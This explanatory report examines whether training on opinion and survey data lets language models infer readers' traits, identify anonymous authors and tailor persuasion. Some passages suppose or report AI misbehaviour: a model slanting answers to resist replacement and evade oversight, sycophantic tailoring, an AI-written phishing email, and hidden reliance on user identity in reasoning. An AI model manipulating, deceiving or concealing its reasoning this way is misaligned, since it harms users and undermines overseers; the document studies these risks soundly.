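# Whether training on human opinion data could let AI systems model and manipulate their readers

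## What is the worry, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Developers train large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public internet. This writing includes a great deal about what people think, such as forum arguments, product reviews, poll results and reports of experiments on how people make choices. Some people worry that a system trained on this writing learns how its readers think, who would oppose a given plan and what would persuade them. A company, a customer or the system itself could then use this knowledge to manipulate its readers.

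### How people state the worry

*Should you be posting on the open internet* appeared in January 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The poster likes writing in public but increasingly fears that this will later expose them to persuasion and extortion by AI systems that are good at drawing clues from text. A system could keep learning from one person's collected posts, work out what that person cares about, and approach them in whatever way leaves them sympathetic and vulnerable. It could use patterns that human readers tend to miss. The harms the poster lists range from ordinary advertising to personalised scams, impersonation and the outright replacement of individuals. Blocking unwanted messages would not be enough, because people the poster already deals with could use the same public material.

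The poster also has a technical reason for expecting this to get worse. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it predicts a person's next sentence better if it has learned what sort of person is writing. Persuasion also looks trainable with personas and user data, and companies that want personalised products have reasons to improve these skills. The poster guesses that models will soon be superhuman at them. The post also lists downsides of going silent, which several replies discuss.

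An earlier LessWrong post, *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, rests on the principle that a manipulator needs a good simulation of its target, and that more data about you makes a better simulation. One commenter pointed out that this conflates two dangers. A powerful system could use data about you to single you out, and it could use data about millions of other people to build a general model of human behaviour that would work on you even if you had never posted anything. Another commenter, who had worked for several years on machine learning for targeted advertising, thought that most people fall into groups anyway, and that a strategy fitted to a group will work on its members.

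The worry is much stronger than a fear about one's own old posts. People have written enormous amounts about what they believe, what they fear and what once changed their minds. A model trained on this writing learns how people make judgements and where their judgement is weak. After reading a few paragraphs by someone new, it can estimate how that person thinks and choose its words to suit them. It can do this in millions of separate conversations that no outsider compares. Staying off the internet gives a person little protection, because the model learns mostly from what other people have written.

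### How opinion data reaches a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such systems in stages. During pretraining, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or specialises it for some task. The developer may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, including those that human raters prefer. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. The weights mostly hold patterns from the training data rather than copies of documents, though some passages are memorised.

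Text can also reach a model after training. A model's context is all the text it receives when it is used: the user's question, instructions from the company that runs the service, pasted documents, and web pages that the system looks up. A survey published this morning can therefore influence the answers of a model whose training ended last year.

Opinion data means records of what people think or say they would do, such as survey answers, interviews and posts. One example is a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). In it, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited, up from 47% a year earlier and 39% the year before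 that. Of all adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

Those are published totals. Microdata from the same kind of survey has one row per respondent, so an analyst can see how each person's answers are related. For example, an analyst could test whether people who are concerned about AI also distrust scientists, holding age and education fixed. Pew releases microdata for much of its research after a delay. Anyone with a free account can download a file on AI from August 2024 from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 158*. The results table from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that Pew asked the panel the same question about concern and excitement in that round.

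A survey, even with every row available, records where people stand, while persuasion-outcome data records what somebody said to them and how their views or actions changed afterwards. Experiments routinely produce this second kind of data. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to rate a belief from 0 to 100, had most of them discuss it with a model for at least five exchanges, and then asked for the rating again before giving them tasks that included committing money. Anyone who keeps the conversations together with the two ratings has a record of what was said before each change in belief.

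Such records could be bought in bulk. The LessWrong essay *Risks from AI persuasion* roughly estimates that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 5 million hours of people chatting with a system and then reporting their opinions. At ten minutes a chat, that is 30 million examples. The essay adds that this would be an imperfect signal, because opinions reported straight after a conversation are short-term and may not be what people really believe.

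Some versions of the worry extend to research on human judgement in general. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposed banning behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example of each.

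Researchers instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. One participant wrote that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel girders of the twin towers. GPT-4 wrote back that jet fuel does burn below steel's melting point, but that steel can fail without melting and loses about half its strength at 650°C. The participant could look up each of those statements and reject the conclusion if they were wrong.

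The example of manipulation is a phishing email, a message meant to trick someone into giving away information or access. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it from an AI-written profile of the target. The email, signed by a "research coordinator", praised the target's recent paper on detecting phishing, proposed a research collaboration, and asked the target to follow a link to the project.

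Both messages used information about the reader, so tailoring alone does not make a message manipulative. The email could work only if its recipient was mistaken about who wrote it and why.

Researchers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and they count the attempt as a harm even when it fails. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, where the influencer pursues an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Emotional appeals are also hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues include them among the ordinary means of persuasion, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that bypasses the merits of an argument.

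The choice of definition matters because a chatbot that states only true facts, but selects them on behalf of an advertiser it never mentions, would pass a test for falsehoods and fail a test for hidden aims. The European Union's AI Act is narrower than either test, banning subliminal and exploitative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion.

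The LessWrong poster also fears extortion, which is coercion rather than persuasion or manipulation in the usual sense. Coercion narrows a person's options by threat. An extortionist needs a secret, or knowledge of what the victim cannot bear to lose, but doesn't need a theory of how the victim forms opinions.

### Who might use the capability

Organisations publish surveys on AI for ordinary reasons. GovAI, an AI policy research group, argues in *What does the public think about AI?* that such surveys help developers make informed choices and civil society groups advocate. The Pew figures could serve three different kinds of user.

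One possible manipulator is the company or state that runs the model. It controls the training and usually writes instructions that the model receives with every conversation but the user never sees. Suppose a developer wants to defeat a law that would restrict AI in hiring. McClain and Park found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Knowing this, the developer could have its assistant answer young users' questions about work in a normal, polite way but give only the reassuring evidence.

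Customers have less control over the model than its provider does, but their purposes vary more. Someone who pays for access cannot normally alter the original training, but can paste the Pew tables into the context and ask for a different leaflet for each age group. A trade union might do this openly, with accurate claims and its name on the leaflet. A fraudster might use the same tables to target worried young adults with a fake retraining course. The provider's usage rules and the model's refusals hinder such customers, but they don't prevent manipulation by the provider itself.

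A model could also manipulate users in pursuit of its own aims. If training had left it with a tendency to avoid being replaced, and it had the survey in its context, it could work out which users were likely to favour tighter limits on AI and slant its answers to them about its own faults. Bengio and colleagues mention manipulation as one way AI systems might evade oversight in a loss-of-control scenario, where a system comes to operate outside anyone's control.

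The aim could also be much more ordinary than self-preservation. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. If such a system could also roughly predict which groups fear for their jobs, it might tell an anxious 25-year-old that AI will take their job and an optimistic one that it won't. It would do this without anyone at the company asking for it, because each reader will give high ratings to answers they agree with.

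### Six assumptions

For opinion data to be the thing that puts readers at risk, all of the following have to hold, at least to some degree.

1. The data reaches the system through training or context. A developer might filter it out or never collect it. Pew's summary tables are on open web pages, whereas its microdata requires an account. Data that was missing from training can still arrive later, if a user pastes it in or the system finds it in a search.

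2. It adds something the system could not already infer. Models also train on novels, advice columns, court reports and several decades of people arguing about other things. If ordinary writing already gives away a reader's age, politics and worries, then a survey of people like that reader may add very little.

3. Knowledge of groups is enough, or carries over to individuals. That 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited leaves open what any particular 24-year-old feels. A campaign that sends a million messages can tolerate being wrong about many of the recipients. An extortionist with one victim can't.

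4. Predicting opinions helps to change them. A pollster may forecast an election to within a point and have no idea how to win it. For this assumption to hold, knowing where people stand has to lead to a better choice of what to say to them, and the tailored message has to beat the best message that one could send to everybody.

5. Someone, or the system itself, has a motive to use this. *Risks from AI persuasion* puts digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at tens of billions, and expects demand from ideological groups as well. Against that, a would-be manipulator has to count the cost of discovery and the cheaper methods already on offer. For the model itself, the question is whether training produces aims or habits that manipulation would serve.

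6. People meet the attempt and do not resist it. A message has to get in front of its target, which costs money. The target may also hear the other side, distrust the source, or ask a friend.

The consequences depend on which assumption is false. If assumption 2 is false, AI systems may still manipulate people very effectively, but they won't need the opinion data to do it, so withholding the data will protect nobody. If assumption 4 is false, the data makes a system better at forecasting but not at persuading. That could still help someone who wants to know where opposition will come from and act before it organises. If assumption 5 or 6 is false, the capability exists but does little harm for now. This is less reassuring, because motives and habits can change faster than a trained model's abilities fade.

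What has to be true also depends on who is trying to manipulate people. A state running a mass campaign needs only the part of assumption 3 that concerns groups. A model acting to avoid replacement might need to influence only the few employees who oversee it, and those employees' own messages are a much better guide for that than a national survey.

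## What can a language model tell about a person from their writing?

Survey data can add to a system's knowledge of its readers only where ordinary writing leaves gaps, and for some writers those gaps are small. A model can often estimate a stranger's age, sex or location from their posts, and the newest models can name some prolific writers from a single unsigned text. The same models almost never identify people who have published little, and their guesses about these people's traits can rely on stereotypes.

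### Why predicting the next word rewards guessing the author

Suppose that nurses and software engineers each write half the posts on a forum. A model reads a post containing the phrase "on nights this week", which nurses on this forum write four times as often as engineers do. The phrase shifts the odds from even to 4 to 1 in favor of a nurse, so the model should now give an 80% probability that the author is a nurse.

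This changes what the model should predict next. Suppose the next word would be "ward" 30% of the time if the author is a nurse, and 5% of the time if the author is an engineer. The best forecast is an average weighted by how likely each kind of author now is: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. A model that missed the clue would stay at 17.5%. Pretraining adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, so over many posts a model that picks up such clues scores better. A second, independent clue that is three times likelier from a nurse would raise the odds that the author is a nurse to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Weak clues can add up to a confident guess within a paragraph or two.

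In general, writing *a* for a possible author:

P(next word | text) = sum over all *a* of P(*a* | text) × P(next word | text, *a*)

Here P(*a* | text) is proportional to P(*a*) × P(text | *a*), where P(*a*) is how common such authors are and P(text | *a*) is how likely they were to write this text.

Language models are trained only on documents, with no direct evidence of what the writers wanted or believed. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model predicting the next word can still infer properties of whoever probably produced the text, including their beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then influence what the model writes. He based this on a survey of findings from models he described as error-prone.

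*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) similarly treats each document as a hidden context followed by words that depend on it. A predictor that uses only the last few words of a passage set in a bar might miss the setting and continue with "three course menu". The paper also mentions an alternative in which the early word "bar" affects later words directly, without any hidden context. So the formula above describes an ideal predictor's forecasts, and a network could come close to them without storing anything like a separate guess about the author. Researchers still disagree about whether models store one.

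The same reward applies to recipes, bug reports and arguments about football, which counts against the assumption that opinion data adds much. The formula also implies that a model will mistake somebody who writes unlike most people of their age or background for somebody of a different age or background, because P(*a*) reflects who wrote the training text.

### Age, location and other traits

Guessing a writer's personal traits from text is called attribute inference. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of language models on this task in *Beyond Memorization*. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, and labelled them by hand for age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then had nine models infer the same labels from the comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and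 one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time.

In one example, a person complains about "waiting for a hook turn" at a nasty junction on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Software that strips personal details out of text did not prevent such inferences, because the models used regional phrases and context that the software left in. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers would and took 1/240 of the time.

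The 85% figure measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader on fairly revealing text. The researchers did not have the writers' true ages and incomes, so human readers inferred them, and labelled a profile only where they could. The comments also came only from forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The labellers did have advantages over the models, since they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases. A stalker could always read one person's posts closely. The main change in 2023 was the lower price, which let anybody do this to thousands of people.

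Accuracy has varied in later work. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, measured about 50% accuracy on open-source models before applying any defence. This does not mean that the ability has declined, because they used different models from earlier work and partly synthetic texts. They also point out that models that refuse to explain bomb-making usually answer a request to guess someone's age, because it looks harmless.

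Even very simple methods can detect some personal traits from writing. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers on them, without using a chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.24 to 0.25 higher than always guessing the most common group for gender, being under 25 and coming from the United States. The gain was slightly smaller for four personality traits, at 0.20 to 0.23. The researchers reported only the pairings of forum and trait that had looked promising in early runs.

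Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested models on atypical writers. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally, called happiness a concept with many interpretations, and was content with life but unsure about being happy. The 45-year-old wanted season tickets for ice hockey. In July 2026 Lee asked six models to match the three answers to the writers' ages and sexes. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models estimated the ages without being given options.

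| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Open-ended estimates of the 17-year-old's age that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

An open-ended estimate counted as right if it fell within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. The three weakest models attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 81% to 90% of sessions. The averaging formula predicts this mistake, because formal, hedged prose mostly comes from adults. A sensible guesser would also make it, but would not be 88% sure. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that writers adapt their style to their audience improved one model by 21 percentage points and had no detectable effect on the three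 weakest.

Lee chose three texts that go against the stereotype, so the table doesn't show how often models misjudge age in general. It does show that a model can do well at choosing among three named options but badly when it has to estimate an age unaided, as it would for a company profiling strangers.

### Naming the author

Identifying the author of an unsigned text means choosing among several billion people, whereas most traits have only a handful of possible values. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, posted 1 December 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that models can sometimes name the right person. The researchers gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, the observations behind the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models had no web access, tools, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison,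 so beyond the text itself they could use only what they had retained from training.

A test like this fails if the model's training data included the text next to its author's name. Desai and colleagues therefore collected 18,677 texts that were either private or very recent. The largest group was 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. One co-author of the study, who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part alone, with ethics approval, so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews. The other texts were 398 private reviews that six researchers contributed, 1,559 reviews from journals that publish them, 120 papers on language technology, 206 pieces of fiction and 1,258 Reddit comments. All of the public texts appeared online after 22 September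 2026.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 managed 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. The 55% allows for small differences in names, such as a missing middle name, and requiring an exact match lowers it to 50%. Someone trying to unmask a reviewer could also download the conference's public list of reviewers. With those 3,672 names in the prompt, Fable 5.2 went from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. The highest possible score with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had chosen not to appear on it.

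On Reddit, the task was to name the account behind a comment. Fable 5.2 did so for 31% of comments, nearly double the 17% of Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. The rate was 2% for people who had not posted in the comment's forum during the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts there, and 69% for those with more than 500. Fable 5.2 named the account for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ and for 13% in one about anthropology. A username connects the new comment to everything else the account has posted, although it is not a legal name.

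Fable 5.2's confidence scores make it a greater threat to anonymity than its average accuracy suggests, because an attacker can discard the low-confidence answers and keep a short list that is mostly correct. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with a confidence of 80% or higher. In Lee's age test, however, the stated confidence of five of the six models was unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when accuracy was lower. The difference between the tasks could explain this, though the two studies also used different models. Confidence in a name may depend on whether the model has learned the author's work, whereas a stereotype about age may produce the same confidence whether or not it fits the writer.

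The models used both what a text said and how it said it. They named 80% of the journal reviewers who had cited their own work, but self-citation explains only part of the result, since Fable 5.2 also named 17% of the other reviewers. For one review, it relied on the writer's statement that they mainly research wellbeing, a specialist argument about economic growth, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. To test how much of this came simply from knowing who works on what, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 descriptions of 34 new papers and asked it to name two people in the field. It named one of the true authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus 5.5 was right for 76%.

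### Authors the model has not read

Nobody outside the AI companies can search their models' training data, so Desai and colleagues instead gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, it identified the account all five times for 93% of comments from the most familiar accounts and 0.4% of comments from unfamiliar ones.

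A self-rating is indirect evidence about training data, but other measures support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 identified 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of those by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there. More computation helps mainly with slightly familiar accounts. When Fable 5.2 reasoned at its highest setting instead of its lowest, accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on these accounts and from 0% to 8% on unfamiliar ones, but hardly changed on very familiar ones.

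The same knowledge lets a model imitate people, which was one of the LessWrong poster's fears. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it had both rated familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated familiar nor identified. A model was the only judge, so the test doesn't show whether the imitations would fool the person's friends.

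If a model's training data doesn't include a person's writing, an attacker can give the model samples of it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, that listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author for 1.2% of the articles when the system had only web search, and for 78.1% when it had a database of journalists and samples of their work, prepared by the researchers. Newer models would presumably need less help, but someone who has samples from every likely author can search for people whom no model would recognise unaided.

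These findings are fairly reassuring for anonymous survey respondents. Most survey answers are choices among fixed options, which reveal no writing style. A row of microdata also has no name attached, so training on it can't teach a model to link that person to a writing style. If the survey has an open question, a respondent who has published little is like the unfamiliar reviewers and Reddit users, whom the models almost never identified. The risk is real for a respondent who writes a long answer in the same style as the hundreds of posts they publish each year, or whose employer runs the survey and has everyone's emails.

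Survey respondents can also be identified from the facts they give, regardless of how they write. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a few facts, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. A survey file with that much detail would expose people even without language models.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

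A chatbot can adapt to somebody without knowing who they are. Its user model is what it has inferred about the person it is talking to and uses in its replies. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the user is over 64. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the user's age.

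The researchers had no suitable collection of real chats with users of known age and income, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write thousands of conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added "I think the age of this user is", or the same with another trait, to the end of each conversation and trained probes to predict the trait from the activations at the last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

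They then changed the activations to see whether the chatbot's answers would change. For each trait, they asked 30 questions while pushing the activations towards one value or the other, such as low or high status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who saw only that answer could not tell that other people got a different one.

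Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since questioned what the probe scores mean. He predicted the same four traits without looking inside the model at all, using a classifier that saw only which short sequences occurred in the conversation's text. It scored 92% to 98%, and every one of the original reading probes fell within its margin of error. Garg proposes to judge a probe by how much it adds:

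share of the gap closed = (probe score − text-only score) ÷ (best possible score − text-only score)

If the text alone gives a score of 0.95 and the maximum is 1, a probe that scores 0.96 closes a fifth of a small gap, which could easily be due to chance. The text-only score was high because the imaginary users had instructions to make their trait show. Garg concludes that the accuracies cannot show whether the language model has an internal model of the user.

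His objection does not apply to the second half of the experiment, where changing the activations changed the answers, although changing them artificially may have effects that no ordinary conversation has. The dispute matters less to the worry about manipulation than it seems to. If simple patterns of wording are enough to reveal a user's income, that information is available to the model wherever it is stored, and the important question is whether the model's replies depend on the user's income.

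In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts from a collection of attempts to misuse models. After each one, they asked a language model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of its user and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then trained a small add-on that compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the same model. The second copy isn't given the conversation, so it can match the first copy's answers only if the 128 numbers carry what the first copy had inferred about the user.

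Editing those numbers changed the inferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit towards a chosen value, such as from male to female, flipped 78% of the answers about that trait. The same kind of edit to the ordinary activations flipped 21%, and a random edit flipped 13%. The edits also flipped 37% of the answers about the other traits, and their advantage over the comparison edits was smaller in the two other models tested. Edits also changed open-ended replies, such as which film the model recommended, and editing the user's apparent intentions affected how the model handled some requests.

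This work supports Garg's doubts about staged conversations. Probes trained on messages in which users announced their traits scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.43 on what the model had inferred from natural ones. The work also suggests that much of a user model is generic. The 128 numbers were very similar from one conversation to the next, and their average described an apolitical, middle-income European man. Holmov and colleagues measured only what the model inferred about its users. They had no record of who those users were and warn that the inferences may be wrong or stereotyped.

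### How inferences change the replies

Implicit personalisation means adjusting answers to traits that the user never mentioned. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured it in five models using pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair hinted at the user's race, gender or age, for example through a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa or a question about playground games, and the other contained no such hints. Both ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models. Hints that the user was white changed them in none, and the results for other groups varied by model.

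Larger changes often came with larger differences in the activations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing that difference could suppress the change, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made the stereotyping worse. How well the removal worked depended heavily on the model and the trait. These results are better evidence than the probe scores that a model uses what it infers, at least in models of this modest size.

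Evidence from the largest models concerns famous people. Some coding tools put the user's email address into the context. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this to present Claude models with 280 different users. Claude treated prominent AI figures slightly differently from ordinary members of the public. With the prominent figures, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. For one well-known researcher, the drop in confidence was 5 points. These effects are small, and the experiment doesn't show how a model adapts to ordinary users, because they served as the baseline. More worryingly, the models mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of the reasoning that the researchers checked, so anyone reading that reasoning would have missed the difference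 in behaviour.

A user model can also persist after the conversation ends. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that condense a person's history into a profile, a set of preferences or a list of numbers, and use it in later decisions. An assistant that keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants unprompted has probably stored something about its user's diet, and outsiders who deal with the assistant can infer this too. Over months, such a profile could hold far more about one person than a survey does.

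### Knowing who someone is and knowing what would move them

Recognising a person, knowing their traits and knowing what would change their mind are separate abilities. Fable 5.2 can recognise a reviewer from a citation habit and a few British spellings. That would help an extortionist or an impersonator, who could then find everything the reviewer has published. But published positions, like survey answers, mostly show what a person thinks, not what would change their mind.

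Traits are more useful to an advertiser but less informative about the individual. Young adults in the Pew survey were fairly evenly divided over AI, so a chatbot that correctly infers that a user is young still has little basis for predicting that user's view. One of the 13 traits that Holmov and colleagues asked about is closely related to persuasion, namely whether the user prefers anecdotes, intuition, data or theory. But nobody checked the model's guesses against the users' real preferences or tested an argument on the users.

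None of the experiments in this section recorded anyone changing their mind. Finding out what would persuade a particular person takes other evidence, such as tests of digital twins, which try to predict a person's new answers from their old ones, and trials that compare tailored messages with general ones. The models in these studies inferred people's traits from comments, reviews and chats, without any survey. If opinion data helps, it is more likely to help after a system has inferred that a reader is 24 and worried about work, by showing what such people think about a question the reader has not yet discussed.

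## Does training on survey answers help a model predict what groups think?

Further training on survey answers makes a model better at predicting how groups will answer, even on questions that weren't in its training data. The gain is large when the training data includes other answers to the same question and modest when the whole study is new. Models without this training can also roughly predict what groups think, although one of the latest such models predicted the results of the November 2026 US midterm elections less accurately than ordinary polls did.

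### Making and scoring synthetic respondents

A synthetic respondent is a language model told to answer a survey as a particular kind of person would. A researcher might write "a 24-year-old woman in Ohio who rents her home and leans Democratic", add the survey question, and record the reply. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions, in proportions that match the population, gives a synthetic sample that the researcher can tabulate like a poll.

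To score the sample, researchers compare how its answers are spread over the options with how real people's answers are spread. A common measure is total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over all options of |share of people − share of model answers|

Suppose 40% of people say they are very worried about something, 30% fairly worried, 20% not very worried and 10% not worried at all, while the synthetic sample gives 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 30. The distance is half of that, 15 points or 0.15, which is the share of synthetic respondents who would have to change their answer for the two results to match. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

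Someone who knew nothing and gave each option 25% would score 0.20 on the same question, so the model's 0.15 is only a little better than an uninformed guess.

Total variation distance also treats every wrong option alike. Wasserstein distance measures how far answers have to move along an ordered scale to make the two distributions match. In the example, 5% of the answers have to move one step, 5% two steps and 5% three steps, an average of 0.3 steps per respondent.

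Both measures apply to groups. A synthetic sample can match a poll closely even if many of its members give different answers from the real people they represent, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### Early results

Argyle and colleagues drew attention to the method in 2023 with *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and had it predict their votes. The predicted totals came close to the real ones, overall and in most demographic groups. Later accounts disagree on whether the study checked its predictions for individuals. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* says the predictions matched respondents' own votes 90% of the time, while Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, write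 that Argyle and colleagues deliberately did not evaluate individual matches.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) reported less encouraging results. It compared models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups and found that the models systematically resembled some groups and political camps more than others.

Accurate averages can also hide a model's failure to capture disagreement within a population. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate how they felt about 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those of the real survey, but its individual ratings varied less from one respondent to the next. If half of a population rates a group at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, a model that always gives 50 gets the average right but misses the division, which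 matters to anyone trying to predict where opposition will come from.

### Playing a person and estimating a percentage

Some researchers report that models reproduce public opinion well, and others report that they produce stereotypes. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this conflict comes from mixing up two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of a group would choose each option.

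Researchers tested three open base models and their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy that Pew asked in 2019. The models had to match the answers of the public as a whole and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes, and Protestants.

For emulation, each model answered in its own words, as if in an interview, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. This avoids a known problem with multiple-choice tests, where models often favour an option for its position or letter. The second model's sorting agreed fairly well with a human expert's, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the error in emulation could come from the sorting. The table gives the average total variation distance, where lower is better.

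| Model | Estimating percentages | Answering as individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Equal share for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

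All three base models were better than their post-trained versions at answering as individuals, while two of the three post-trained models were better at estimating percentages. By this measure, though, the base models answering as individuals did only about as well as giving every option an equal share, and the post-trained ones did much worse. The base models look better on the Wasserstein distance, at 0.42 to 0.46 steps against 0.58 for equal shares, so their wrong answers tended to be near the right ones.

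Base models also typically shrank the differences between groups' answers to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models were better at capturing which groups resemble each other.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training turns a model that can write like many different people into one helpful assistant, which gives its own impression of a Republican when asked to play one. A request for percentages suits this assistant well because it is an ordinary factual question. The post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times more alike in their word pairs than the base models' replies. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also consider possible, is that post-training just makes a model's output less varied. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

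A chatbot can therefore be poor at role-playing survey respondents and still predict public opinion fairly well. When simply asked for percentages, Claude Opus 4.6 got the best score in the table, with about half the error of assigning every answer an equal share. Tests that score only the role-playing will understate what a company could learn about its users from such a model.

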